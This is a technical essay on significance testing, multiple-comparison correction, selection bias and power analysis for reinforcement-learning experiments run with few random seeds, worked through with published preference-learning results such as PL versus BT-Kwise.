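The Mann-Whitney test, the unpaired relative of the Wilcoxon test, did badly when the groups' score distributions had different shapes, because it assumes that they have the same shape and spread. More seeds make this worse, since a larger sample makes the difference in shape easier to detect. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) used Mann-Whitney tests with 50 to 100 seeds to compare ways for a learning agent to consult an existing controller. The methods it compared fail in different ways, so some of the significant results could reflect the shape of the scores' distributions as well as their typical level.

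Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test with a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, to keep the actual false positive rate below 5%. They advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 seeds and against permutation tests with fewer than 10. The Button Press result would not pass the 0.01 threshold, which requires a $t$ above 4.60 with five matched seeds.

The advice on the bootstrap is well supported, but the advice on permutation tests probably isn't. An unpaired permutation test shuffles the scores between the two groups and checks how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one. With two scores per group, the four scores can be divided in only six ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 1/3 and the test can never give a significant result at the 0.05 level. Colas and colleagues nevertheless report that it found a significant difference in 30%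 of simulations with two scores per group and a true difference of half a standard deviation.

A permutation p-value of zero most likely comes from a program that left the observed arrangement out of its count of arrangements at least as extreme. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages make this kind of mistake when they draw shuffles at random, and that it raises the false positive rate. The usual correction is to add one to both the number of extreme shuffles and the total, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the corrected test is exact. With five matched seeds, random draws are unnecessary because a program can list all 32 sign combinations.

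*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) used a permutation test to compare language-model answers to survey questions under several rewordings of the prompt. With only five rewordings, the test gave slightly too few false positives in some settings, because so few p-values were possible. We should expect this from a correct permutation test on a very small sample.

Colas and colleagues simulate only comparisons between separate groups of runs. A paired t-test on matched seeds is a one-sample t-test on the differences, so simulations of the one-sample test are more relevant here. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated both one-sample and two-sample tests 100,000 times per setting. With five normally distributed values, the one-sample test gave false positives 5.0% of the time, as intended. With values from a heavily skewed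 distribution, the rate was 15.3% for three values and still 13.9% for 15. The two-sample test on the same skewed distribution, with three values per group, had a rate of only 3.4%.

The two-sample test did better because both groups came from the same skewed distribution, and subtracting one mean from the other cancels the skew. The skew can also cancel when seeds are matched. If PL and BT-Kwise had identical distributions of scores, swapping the two labels would change nothing, so the paired differences would be symmetric around zero even if the scores were skewed.

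All-or-nothing scores alone are therefore less likely to produce false positives than they appear. Suppose two identical methods each score 100 on half the seeds and 0 on the rest, independently of each other. The differences are then −100, 0 or 100. With five seeds, the paired t-test is significant only if one method wins on at least four seeds and loses on none, which happens about 2% of the time (calculated from the binomial distribution).

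The paired t-test is much less reliable when the two methods have the same mean success rate but differently shaped distributions. Suppose every policy from one method succeeds from 20% of starting positions, while the other method has a 20% chance on each seed of producing a perfect policy and otherwise produces a useless one. Both average 20%. In about a third of five-seed studies ($0.8^5$ = 33%), the second method fails on every seed, all the differences lie near 20 points, and the test nearly always finds the first method better. The false positive rate is about 30%.

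An exact test would not fix this. With seven seeds, the second method fails on all seven in 21% of studies, and the sign-flip test then gives p = 0.016. The test requires the differences to be symmetric under the null hypothesis, but here they are not, even though the means are equal. With five seeds, the test avoids this error only because it never rejects the null hypothesis.

The example is invented, but it resembles a comparison between a steady method and one that rarely works but succeeds completely when it does. On Button Press, the two methods' scores vary by similar amounts, so a false positive rate of 30% is unlikely. But BT-Kwise scored zero on three of five seeds. If it occasionally learns the task well on other seeds, the five observed scores underestimate its mean, and no test on those scores can detect that.

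De Winter sees no objection in principle to a t-test with as few as two observations. That is right for the false positive rate when the data are normally distributed. The results for skewed data are a good reason to treat a p-value of 0.045 from five success-rate differences as approximate, and to take one of 0.001 more seriously.

### Exact tests in recent studies

Adding a matched seed halves the smallest p-value that a two-sided sign-flip test can give, which is $2/2^n$ for $n$ seeds.

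| Matched seeds | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest two-sided p-value | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

The test therefore needs at least six seeds to reach 0.05. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes claiming an improvement only if the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05 and a bootstrap interval lies above zero. In experiments on image and news classification with three matched seeds, no comparison met both conditions. Du presents this result as healthy caution and attributes it to the small number of differences, but even a gain of 50 points on every seed would have failed the rule. Du expects the rule to detect moderate gains from five seeds on, but the table shows that with five it would still detect nothing, apart from occasional errors when a program draws the signs at random.

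Du's results also show how much the statistical methods can differ. In one news experiment the average gain was 1.03 points. The bootstrap interval ran from 0.76 to 1.20, the sign-flip p-value was 0.24, and Welch's test gave 0.003. The bootstrap interval deserves little weight. With three differences, a simple bootstrap interval always runs from the smallest to the largest, because 3.7% of resamples consist only of the smallest difference. That range contains the true median only about 75% of the time. Du uses a refined version of the bootstrap, but refinement can't make up for having only three differences.

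The experiments do not measure false positives either. In Du's "no improvement" condition, the two programs were identical and ran on the same seeds, so every difference was zero and every test gave p = 1. A useful check would compare the same program on different seeds, as Colas and colleagues did.

Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, used seven matched seeds, enough for an exact test to work. Their method, AMSC, learns tasks in sequence, reusing policies from earlier ones. For each comparison, they calculated one score per seed and ran a sign-flip test over all 128 combinations of signs. They also report that the smallest possible p-value is 0.016, which helps readers interpret the many entries with that value in their tables.

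On one set of tasks, AMSC's average learning score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.7 higher than training from scratch and about 0.1 higher than a rival method, MOSAIC. Both comparisons have p = 0.016 because AMSC did better on all seven seeds in each, so a reader has to look at the size of the difference to see that the first result is much stronger. With seven seeds, a t-test would distinguish the two cases only if the reader trusts its assumption of normality.

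Nath and colleagues also give bootstrap intervals, some of which conflict with the exact tests. On a series of ten robot tasks, the 95% bootstrap interval for AMSC's gain in learning score over training from scratch was 0.02 to 0.12, which excludes zero, but the exact p-value was 0.062. The bootstrap interval is too narrow with only seven seeds, so the p-value is the better guide.

A coarse test can also serve as secondary evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, uses permutation and sign-flip tests throughout. Where only a few rearrangements are possible, it relies mainly on whether the effect exceeds a size fixed in advance, and uses the permutation test as support. A reward-learning study could do the same by stating before training how large a difference in success rate would matter.

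A one-sided test halves the smallest possible p-value, so an exact test on five seeds can reach 1/32 = 0.031. A one-sided test is legitimate only if the researchers choose the direction before they see the scores and would treat a large difference the other way as no finding. Berthelot and colleagues had a reason to use one-sided tests in three cases, because they had predicted from each method's mechanism how it would fail. Katkuri and colleagues were right to use a two-sided test, because earlier researchers disagreed about whether PL or BT-Kwise should do better.

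With five matched seeds, the paired t-test is still the most useful main analysis, provided the paper reports the five differences and the confidence interval alongside the p-value. The paper can also report the exact test's p-value of 0.0625, with a note that this is the smallest value that test can give with five seeds. It should not include a bootstrap interval.

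## Correcting for several comparisons

Katkuri and colleagues report nine p-values for PL against BT-Kwise. The smallest is 0.045, for Button Press with K = 5, and the other eight lie between 0.307 and 0.883. With nine tests at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is much higher than one in 20.

### The family-wise error rate

Suppose that PL and BT-Kwise are equally good in all nine comparisons and that the tests are independent. Each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive, so the chance that all nine avoid one is $0.95^9$, or 63%, and the other 37% of such studies would contain at least one. About 34% would contain a p-value of 0.045 or less, so this result would be unremarkable even if the methods did not differ.

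A family is a set of tests that a researcher judges together, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in it. Colas and colleagues write that this rate increases linearly with the number of tests, which is roughly true only for a few tests. At a 5% threshold per test, linear growth would give a rate of 45% for nine tests and an impossible 250% for 50, whereas the true rate for 50 independent tests is 92%.

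The straight line is still an upper limit, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the events are dependent. The nine tests may be slightly dependent, since they all use seeds 0 to 4, but their family-wise error rate cannot exceed 9 × 5% = 45%.

Bonferroni's correction uses this limit. It keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\alpha$ by testing each of $m$ hypotheses at $\alpha/m$, so that the separate probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$. For nine tests at an overall 0.05, each p-value has to be 0.0056 or less. Multiplying every p-value by nine and keeping the threshold at 0.05 gives the same decisions, so a p-value of 0.045 becomes 0.405. Assuming the tests are independent raises the threshold for each one only to 0.0057.

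### Holm's stepwise correction

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than it needs to be when some of the differences are real. The statistician Sture Holm published an improved version in 1979, and this is the correction that Katkuri and colleagues used. It works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$. If it is larger, stop and reject nothing.
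3. Otherwise, reject that null hypothesis and compare the next p-value with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the one after it with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. All the remaining null hypotheses stand.

The same procedure can be written as a set of adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05:

$$\tilde p_{(i)} = \max_{j \le i}\ \min\big(1,\ (m-j+1)\,p_{(j)}\big).$$

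Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by $m$, the next by $m-1$, and so on, until the largest is multiplied by 1. The maximum in the formula ensures that a comparison never gets a smaller adjusted p-value than one with a smaller original p-value. The table applies the formula to the nine published p-values.

| Comparison | p-value | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
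| Button Press, K = 5 | 0.045 | 9 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Button Press, K = 3 | 0.307 | 8 | 2.46 | 1 |
| Drawer Open, K = 3 | 0.436 | 7 | 3.05 | 1 |
| Drawer Open, K = 5 | 0.607 | 6 | 3.64 | 1 |
| Door Close, K = 5 | 0.830 | 5 | 4.15 | 1 |
| Door Close, K = 3 | 0.836 | 4 | 3.34 | 1 |
| Door Close, K = 4 | 0.839 | 3 | 2.52 | 1 |
| Button Press, K = 4 | 0.845 | 2 | 1.69 | 1 |
| Drawer Open, K = 4 | 0.883 | 1 | 0.883 | 1 |

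Holm's procedure stops at the first step because the smallest p-value, 0.045, is larger than the threshold of 0.0056. Bonferroni uses the same threshold, so when a study's smallest p-value fails it, no result is significant under either method.

Holm's procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\alpha$. Suppose that $m_0$ of the $m$ null hypotheses are true, and consider the first of these that the procedure rejects. All the hypotheses it rejected earlier were false, so there were at most $m - m_0$ of them. At least $m_0$ hypotheses therefore remained, and the threshold at that step was at most $\alpha/m_0$. A false positive thus requires at least one of the $m_0$ true null hypotheses to have a p-value of $\alpha/m_0$ or less. Each has such a p-value with probability at most $\alpha/m_0$, so the probability that at least one does is at most $m_0 \times \alpha/m_0 = \alpha$, whether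 or not the tests are independent.

Holm's correction also rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni's rejects. If a p-value is at most $\alpha/m$, so are all the smaller ones, and none of Holm's thresholds is below $\alpha/m$. Holm's procedure therefore reaches that p-value and rejects its null hypothesis too. Since Holm's method needs almost no extra computation and no further assumptions, there is little reason to use Bonferroni except that it is easier to explain.

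Neither correction fixes p-values that were wrong to begin with. The steady and erratic methods described earlier both average 20% success, so a paired t-test comparing them on five seeds should give a p-value below 0.0056 in only about 0.6% of studies. By an approximate calculation, it would do so in roughly 15%.

### What five seeds would need to pass

With five matched seeds, a p-value of 0.0056 requires a $t$ of about 5.4. Given the spread observed on Button Press with K = 5, this takes a difference of 36 points, almost twice the 19 points that Katkuri and colleagues found. On Door Close with K = 5, where the differences vary much more, it would take 166 points, which is more than the largest possible difference of 100.

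The next table shows how the requirement grows with the number of comparisons in the family. The last column is for the exact sign-flip test, whose smallest possible p-value depends only on the number of seeds.

| Tests in the family | Threshold for the smallest p-value | $t$ needed with five seeds | Difference needed on Button Press, K = 5 | Seeds needed for the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
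| 1 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 18 points | 6 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 4.0 | 26 points | 7 |
| 9 | 0.0056 | 5.4 | 36 points | 9 |

With nine seeds and nine tests, a comparison can pass the first step of the Holm correction under the exact test only if one method wins on every seed. Eight seeds are too few, because the smallest possible adjusted p-value would be 0.07. Researchers therefore need to know how many tests they will run before choosing the number of seeds.

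### What belongs in the family

The size of the family is a matter of judgement, and it can change the result. Someone could argue that each task is a separate question and correct only for the three ranking sizes. The p-value on Button Press would then be 0.135. With a family of two it would still be 0.09, so the result is significant only if this comparison is treated as the only one.

The Button Press test could have gone without correction if Katkuri and colleagues had named it beforehand as the one comparison that mattered. A reasonable rule is to group into one family all the tests that could have led to the same claim. They take the Button Press result as evidence that keeping the full ranking can help, and a significant win for PL on Drawer Open or Door Close would have supported the same claim. All nine tests therefore belong in the family, as they decided.

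Correction is needed when one significant result among several tests would be enough to support a claim. If a researcher will claim that PL is better only if it wins significantly on all three tasks, each test can use 0.05 without correction. That claim is false if there is any task on which PL has no advantage, and the test on that task wrongly finds an advantage at most 5% of the time.

Katkuri and colleagues left two other tests uncorrected, both on Drawer Open with only one ranking per round for PL. One is the comparison with BT-Pairwise described earlier (p = 0.093). In the other, RL-VLM-F outperformed PL by 43 points (p = 0.116). Applying Holm correction to these two tests together would give both an adjusted p-value of 0.186.

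Leaving out the correction did not favour PL here. Katkuri and colleagues wanted to show that PL stays competitive with far fewer VLM calls, so a large p-value suited them, and correction would have made it larger. When researchers hope to find no difference, both correcting for multiple tests and running too few seeds make that result easier to get.

It can be hard to decide which tests to correct together. Berthelot and colleagues compared five ways for a learning agent to consult an existing controller. They tested each method against an agent without a controller in four environments, and applied Holm's correction separately in each environment. The chance of at least one false positive is at most 5% within each family of five tests, but can be as high as 20% across all 20 tests. Correcting separately is defensible if readers want to know which method to use in a particular environment,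 but less so if they are looking for any environment in which a method works.

Berthelot and colleagues kept one important result outside these families. Their theory was that a method called IBRL, which picks whichever action its value estimates favour, would do worse than using no controller when the controller was already nearly as good as the agent could become. On a task with four connected water tanks, a one-sided test supported this with p = 0.031. They explain that they ran it as a single directional test because the correction "would absorb it".

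That is a poor reason for an exemption. Having predicted the result would be a better one, but they write that they identified each failure mode after seeing where it appeared. Their appendix also lists six directional tests, so this wasn't really a single test. Holm's correction over those six would give an adjusted p-value of 0.062 (calculated from the published p-values).

They may not have needed to exempt this comparison from correction, because their main table marks it as significant after correction, using a two-sided test and 100 seeds per method instead of 50. The evidence against IBRL on this task is therefore stronger than the uncorrected test suggests.

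### Registering the families in advance

Readers have to trust that researchers did not choose a family of tests to fit the results. Researchers can remove most of this doubt by preregistering their study, or publishing the hypotheses, tests and families before collecting the data. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this for a study of rewards in small grid worlds with keys and doors.

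The study searched for rewards that help an agent learn by giving it points for events such as seeing something new or picking up an object. One reward, E, came from CMA-ES, a search algorithm that concentrates on regions where earlier candidates did well. Another, R, came from random search with the same budget. Metoyer compared E with R and with two baselines, using 20 new seeds per method on each task. The outcome was the success rate averaged over training, from 0 to 1.

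The plan defined a primary family of three comparisons on a task the search had never used, and a secondary family of six on the two tasks it had used. Metoyer put the plan in a public, time-stamped repository before the search began. Under the plan, a significant difference would count as meaningful only if E's average was at least 0.05 higher.

All three primary comparisons were significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.00015 or less. Four of the six secondary comparisons were also significant, and the other two compared E with R on the tasks used in the search. Splitting the tests into two families allows a total error rate of up to 10%, but Holm's correction over all nine tests together would reject the same seven null hypotheses (calculated from the published p-values).

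One of the failures shows that a registered one-sided test can miss a difference in the opposite direction. On a task where the agent must fetch a key to open a door, R did better than E. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.04 before correction (calculated from the published test statistic). The registered test was only for an advantage of E, so its p-value was 0.981. Metoyer reports this result as a failure and does not claim that R is better.

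A time stamp shows only that the plan existed by a certain moment. The experiment may already have been run privately, and the plan may still be a poor one. But the time stamp lets readers tell planned tests from later ideas, and Metoyer labels every result as one or the other. Katkuri and colleagues do not mention registering their nine comparisons. A page listing the tasks, ranking sizes, seeds and test would have been enough to register them.

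Researchers can avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance. They test each hypothesis at 0.05, starting with the most important, and move to the next only if the result is significant. The family-wise error rate stays at 5%, because a false positive requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the list. A bad order is risky, because one non-significant result at the top prevents any claim about the rest.

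### The case against correcting everything

Colas and colleagues point out that correction makes real differences harder to detect. With five seeds, the loss of power is severe, because the required $t$ roughly doubles when the number of tests goes from one to nine. A study that corrects for all its comparisons may miss every moderate improvement it was meant to detect.

Evidence that depends on what else a researcher tested is also strange. The ten Button Press scores would be the same if nobody had run Door Close. A team that studied only Button Press with K = 5 could report p = 0.045, while Katkuri and colleagues must report 0.405 for the same scores because they made more comparisons. This seems to reward narrow studies, or publishing one study in several pieces.

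The objection is right about the scores but overlooks that Button Press with K = 5 gets attention because it had the smallest p-value of nine. If another comparison had come out at 0.045 instead, that one would be the study's main finding. The team that chose Button Press in advance could not select a comparison by its p-value.

A more serious objection is that the null hypothesis may never be exactly true. PL and BT-Kwise fit different formulas, so their true success rates probably differ at least slightly on every task. If so, no significant result is strictly a false positive, and the risks are instead getting the direction of the difference wrong or exaggerating its size. Correction still offers some protection against both errors, but a confidence interval addresses size more directly.

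The value of correction also depends on how the result will be used. If the result only suggests what to try next, a false lead may take few extra runs to detect. Repeating Button Press at K = 5 with five new seeds would take ten training runs, compared with the 90 behind the nine comparisons, and the single test on the new seeds would need no correction. If the result is meant to persuade other people to adopt PL, the first study needs stronger evidence.

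A less strict alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses (counted as zero when there are none). The usual method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and rejects the $i$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Here $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept, often 0.05. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, whereas Holm's holds for any dependence.

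If the four smallest of nine p-values were 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, and the rest were large, Holm's method would reject only the first null hypothesis, because 0.010 is above its threshold of 0.00625. The Benjamini-Hochberg method would reject all four, because its thresholds are 0.0056, 0.0111, 0.0167 and 0.0222. Each small p-value makes the others more credible, because so many would be unlikely if there were no real differences.

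In the running example, the other eight p-values are too large to reduce the adjustment to the smallest one. Five of them are above 0.8, and the Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment also gives 0.405. If no real differences exist, every rejection is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

False discovery control suits a broad search, such as comparing two methods on all 50 Meta-World tasks to find the kinds of task where one does better, because a few wrong entries in a long list do little harm. When a paper runs nine tests and bases its discussion on one of them, a false positive does much more harm, so Holm's correction is the better choice. If only the overall difference matters, a single pooled test can replace the nine.

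### Selection that no p-value records

Katkuri and colleagues also compare PL with the two pairwise baselines, but they run no statistical tests on this comparison in the main experiment. Their abstract claims that on every task, at least one PL ranking size performs "with or outperforms other methods" in mean success. PL has three chances per task to meet this standard, one for each ranking size, while BT-Pairwise and RL-VLM-F each have one.

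If three settings have the same true success rate, the highest of their three means will usually be too high. For independent, normally distributed means with equal standard errors, the expected excess is

$$\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.85 \text{ standard errors}.$$

On Door Close, PL's standard errors average about 16.5 points, so picking the best score from three equally good settings adds about 14 points on average. PL's best setting, K = 5, scored 54%, and both pairwise baselines scored 39%. If all the methods were equally good, picking PL's best setting would therefore be enough to produce a lead of about 15 points.

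Luck does not necessarily account for exactly 14 of the 15 points. The three PL means were 40%, 48% and 54%, so the best was only 7 points above their average of 47%. With standard errors this large, three equally good settings would typically differ by more, so there is no sign that the ranking size matters on this task. The average is a fairer summary of PL than the best mean, and it leads the baselines by 8 points.

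Katkuri and colleagues describe PL with K = 5 as "substantially outperforming" RL-VLM-F on Door Close, but a paired t-test on the published scores gives p = 0.24 for that comparison and p = 0.54 for the one with BT-Pairwise. Neither p-value is corrected for the choice of K.

Comparing PL with BT-Kwise is fairer because both had three ranking sizes.

| Mean success rate (%) | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
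|---|---|---|---|
| PL, best of three K | 86 | 54 | 41 |
| BT-Kwise, best of three K | 89 | 52 | 45 |
| PL, average over K | 80 | 47 | 30 |
| BT-Kwise, average over K | 85 | 48 | 29 |
| BT-Pairwise | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| RL-VLM-F | 92 | 39 | 28 |

When PL and BT-Kwise have the same number of settings to choose from, BT-Kwise's best setting scores higher than PL's on two of the three tasks. Their averages over the ranking size K are almost the same on Door Close and Button Press. On Button Press, PL beats BT-Pairwise by 3 points if we pick PL's best ranking size, but loses by 8 points otherwise. Giving each method the same number of settings doesn't fully correct for picking the best result, because the amount by which this inflates a score is proportional to the standard error and is therefore larger for a method with more variable results.

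Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias, and stress that it grows with the number of settings. The expected excess is 0.56 standard errors for the best of two equally good settings, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. A researcher can therefore raise a method's reported performance just by trying more settings. Patterson and colleagues add that doing this for a baseline is also harmful, because it sets a standard that a useful new idea may fail to meet.

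Selection can also enter through the choice of examples. Mao and colleagues, who trained language models with coin-toss rewards, illustrate one stage of development with a checkpoint that gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, the most of the 12 checkpoints they tested from that part of training. The mean gains ranged from −11.8 to +26.8, and only three exceeded 10. They disclose the full range, but a reader who sees only the main figure would think gains that large were typical.

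### Fixing the setting or using new seeds

The simplest remedy is to fix K before training. Comparing PL with BT-Kwise then takes three tests, one per task, instead of nine, and PL gets no extra chances to beat the pairwise baselines. Earlier experiments or the cost of VLM calls can guide the choice of K. A study of how ranking size matters can run and report all three values of K, as Katkuri and colleagues do in their tables, without basing its main claim on the best one.

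The other remedy is to choose K with one set of seeds and measure success with another. The published scores could be used to choose K, giving K = 4 for Drawer Open and Button Press and K = 5 for Door Close. Running PL on five new seeds per task would then take 15 more runs and give unbiased success rates for those values of K. Running the two pairwise baselines on the same new seeds would take another 30 runs and allow paired tests.

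Metoyer's study shows how much scores can change on new seeds. The search tested each candidate on three seeds per task, then re-evaluated the three best from each method on ten new seeds. The final comparison used 20 more. The last column is the average of the two tasks, calculated from the published results.

| Reward | Search, 3 seeds | Re-evaluation, 10 seeds | Final comparison, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
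| E, from CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | 0.593 |
| R, from random search | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.581 |

The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell on re-evaluation, by 0.096 to 0.179, as expected from maximization bias. But the scores of all three random-search finalists rose, although they too were the best of 120 candidates. Metoyer says that selection on noisy scores cannot explain this and suggests that the new seeds may have been easier or harder for some rewards. R became the random-search winner because of its re-evaluation score, then scored lower on the final seeds. Any score used to choose a setting can be too high, so the final measurement needs seeds that were not used to choose it.

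Berthelot and colleagues also separated tuning from evaluation. They gave every method 30 tuning attempts per task, with 20 seeds per attempt, and then trained with the best settings on 50 or 100 new seeds. The equal number of attempts matters as well as the new seeds, because a method that gets more attempts may find settings that really are better.

Patterson and colleagues recommend this two-stage approach as a starting point but list two drawbacks. It discards the runs used for selection, and it measures the chosen setting accurately without showing that the setting was the best. The second problem is large with few seeds. If one ranking size were really 15 points better than the other two on Door Close, a comparison with five seeds would identify it only about 60% of the time (calculated with the standard errors above). The final result would then tend to understate what PL could achieve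 with the right K.

They propose repeating both stages many times with new seeds and reporting the average and the spread. For PL on one task, each repetition would take 15 runs to choose K and five to evaluate it, so the 100 repetitions they suggest would take 2,000 runs. That is realistic for small simulated problems but not for a study that queries a commercial VLM throughout training.

Katkuri and colleagues present the freedom to vary the ranking size K as an advantage of PL, because users can adapt K to the task. To do so, users need a way to tell which K works best, and many will not have a ground-truth success test like the simulator's.

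## Deciding how many seeds to run

Eight of the nine comparisons between PL and BT-Kwise gave p-values above 0.3. The two methods may perform about equally well on those tasks, or five seeds may have been too few to reveal a difference. The more plausible explanation depends on the test's power, which is the probability of a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers who calculate power before training can choose enough seeds to answer their question, or learn that it would take more seeds than they can run.

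### The inputs to a plan

A power calculation starts with the smallest difference worth detecting, written $\delta$. Choosing $\delta$ is a judgement about how people will use the result. PL and BT-Kwise send the VLM the same number of queries, so even a gain of 5 points would be worth having. RL-VLM-F needs twice as many calls as BT-Pairwise, so a user might want a gain of 20 points before choosing it.

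The second input is $\sigma_d$, the standard deviation of the paired differences between seeds. The third is the significance threshold $\alpha$, which is lower than 0.05 if the study corrects for several tests. The last is the desired power, usually 80%, which means the study has a one-in-five chance of missing a true difference of size $\delta$. A stricter threshold lowers the power unless the study runs more seeds (Colas et al., 2018).

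These inputs combine in a short calculation. With $n$ seeds, the mean difference has a standard error of $\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}$. To be significant, the observed mean must be at least $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ standard errors from zero, where $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. If the true difference were exactly at that cut-off, half of all studies would fall short. For a power of $1-\beta$, the true difference must lie a further $z_{1-\beta}$ standard errors out:

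$$\delta = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\left(\frac{\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

At a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the first factor is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, or about 7.8. Halving $\delta$ quadruples the required number of seeds.

The formula assumes $\sigma_d$ is known, but a t-test estimates it from the same few seeds. Adding $z_{1-\alpha/2}^2/2$ to $n$, about 2 seeds at a threshold of 0.05, corrects most of the resulting error. An exact calculation uses the noncentral t distribution, which describes how the t-statistic varies between studies when the true difference is not zero.

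### Planning with the running example

The scores that Katkuri and colleagues published can serve as pilot data for a new study. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the five paired differences in each comparison, calculated from those scores.

| | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Door Close | 40 | 41 | 68 |
| Button Press | 27 | 43 | 15 |

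The median standard deviation of the paired differences is 32 points. With that spread and a single test at 0.05, five seeds give 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 54 points. The next table covers smaller differences, using calculations from the noncentral t distribution. Its last column uses a significance threshold of 0.0056, the first Holm threshold for nine tests.

| True difference | Power with 5 seeds, one test | Seeds for 80% power, one test | Seeds for 80% power, first of nine tests |
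|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8% | 83 | 139 |
| 20 points | 19% | 23 | 38 |
| 40 points | 56% | 8 | 13 |

The uncorrected formula would have given 6 seeds instead of 8 for a 40-point difference, and 21 instead of 23 for a 20-point difference. Detecting a 20-point difference with 90% power rather than 80% takes 30 seeds instead of 23.

With five seeds, a comparison has 80% power at the first Holm threshold only if the true difference is about 99 points, and the largest possible difference is 100. A true difference of 20 points would pass that threshold in about 3% of studies. If all nine true differences were 20 points, the study would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result, assuming independent tests and a spread of 32 points in every comparison. The eight large p-values are therefore almost no evidence that PL and BT-Kwise perform equally well. Running all nine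 comparisons with the 38 seeds in the table would take 684 training runs, while the published comparisons used 90.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. When five differences have a standard deviation of 32 points, their mean must be at least 40 points to reach p = 0.05. If the true difference is 20 points, a study with that spread can detect it only if the observed mean is at least twice the true value.

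The difference observed in a pilot is therefore a poor choice for $\delta$, especially if it attracted attention because it was significant. For example, a repeat of Button Press at K = 5 with five new seeds has about a 59% chance of reaching significance if the true difference is the observed 19 points and the true spread is the observed 15. If the true spread is closer to 30 points, as the other two comparisons on this task suggest, the chance falls to about 19%. For 80% power, the repeat would need 7 seeds in the first case and 23 in the second.

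### How far to trust a pilot

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds, estimating the standard deviation of the paired differences, and putting it into the formula. Ten seeds give a better estimate than five, but both estimates are rough. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five seeds, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

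The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so any error in estimating the standard deviation has a larger effect on the number of seeds. The median standard deviation, 32 points, comes from Drawer Open at K = 5. If those five differences were the only pilot data, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 92 points, and detecting a 20-point difference could take from 10 to 170 seeds.

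About 59% of five-seed pilots underestimate the standard deviation, so a plan based on one is more likely to include too few seeds than too many. A cautious researcher can multiply the estimate by 1.56, which gives an 80% chance that the result is at least as large as the true value. This requires almost two and a half times as many seeds. With a ten-seed pilot, the multiplier falls to 1.29.

Combining related comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the spread without more runs. If the true spread on a task is the same for all three ranking sizes, their variances can be averaged, which gives standard deviations of 28 points for Drawer Open, 30 for Button Press and 52 for Door Close. The 95% interval then narrows to between 0.7 and 1.7 times each estimate. Detecting 20 points in a single test would take about 18 seeds on Drawer Open, 21 on Button Press and 55 on Door Close. A study that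 runs the same number of seeds on every task will therefore have much less power on Door Close than on the other two.

A pilot can also mislead because the spread of success rates depends on how good the methods are. The difference between two methods on a single seed is usually close to zero when both nearly always succeed, but it can be 100 points in either direction when each succeeds on about half the seeds. A pilot with an early version of a method may therefore be a poor guide to the spread of the finished version's success rates.

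### Estimates from other studies

Colas and colleagues also measured power with the simulations in their 2019 guide. They shifted one of the two groups by a set amount and counted how often a t-test at the 0.05 significance level detected the shift in 10,000 repetitions. The table gives the results for normally distributed scores.

| Seeds per group | Shift of half a standard deviation | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
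|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| 5 | 11% | 28% | 79% |
| 10 | 18% | 56% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 87% | – |

The results hardly changed when the scores had two peaks. With five seeds per group, power was 26% for a shift of one standard deviation and 79% for a shift of two. This is reassuring for success rates, which often cluster near 0% and 100%. The bootstrap reached 46% power for a shift of one standard deviation, but only because it rejects the null hypothesis too easily.

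The shifts in this table are in standard deviations of one method's scores, not of the paired differences. If matched scores are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the differences is 1.41 times that of the scores. A paired test on five seeds then detects a shift of one standard deviation 23% of the time and a shift of two 66% of the time (calculated from the noncentral t distribution), somewhat less often than the unpaired test.

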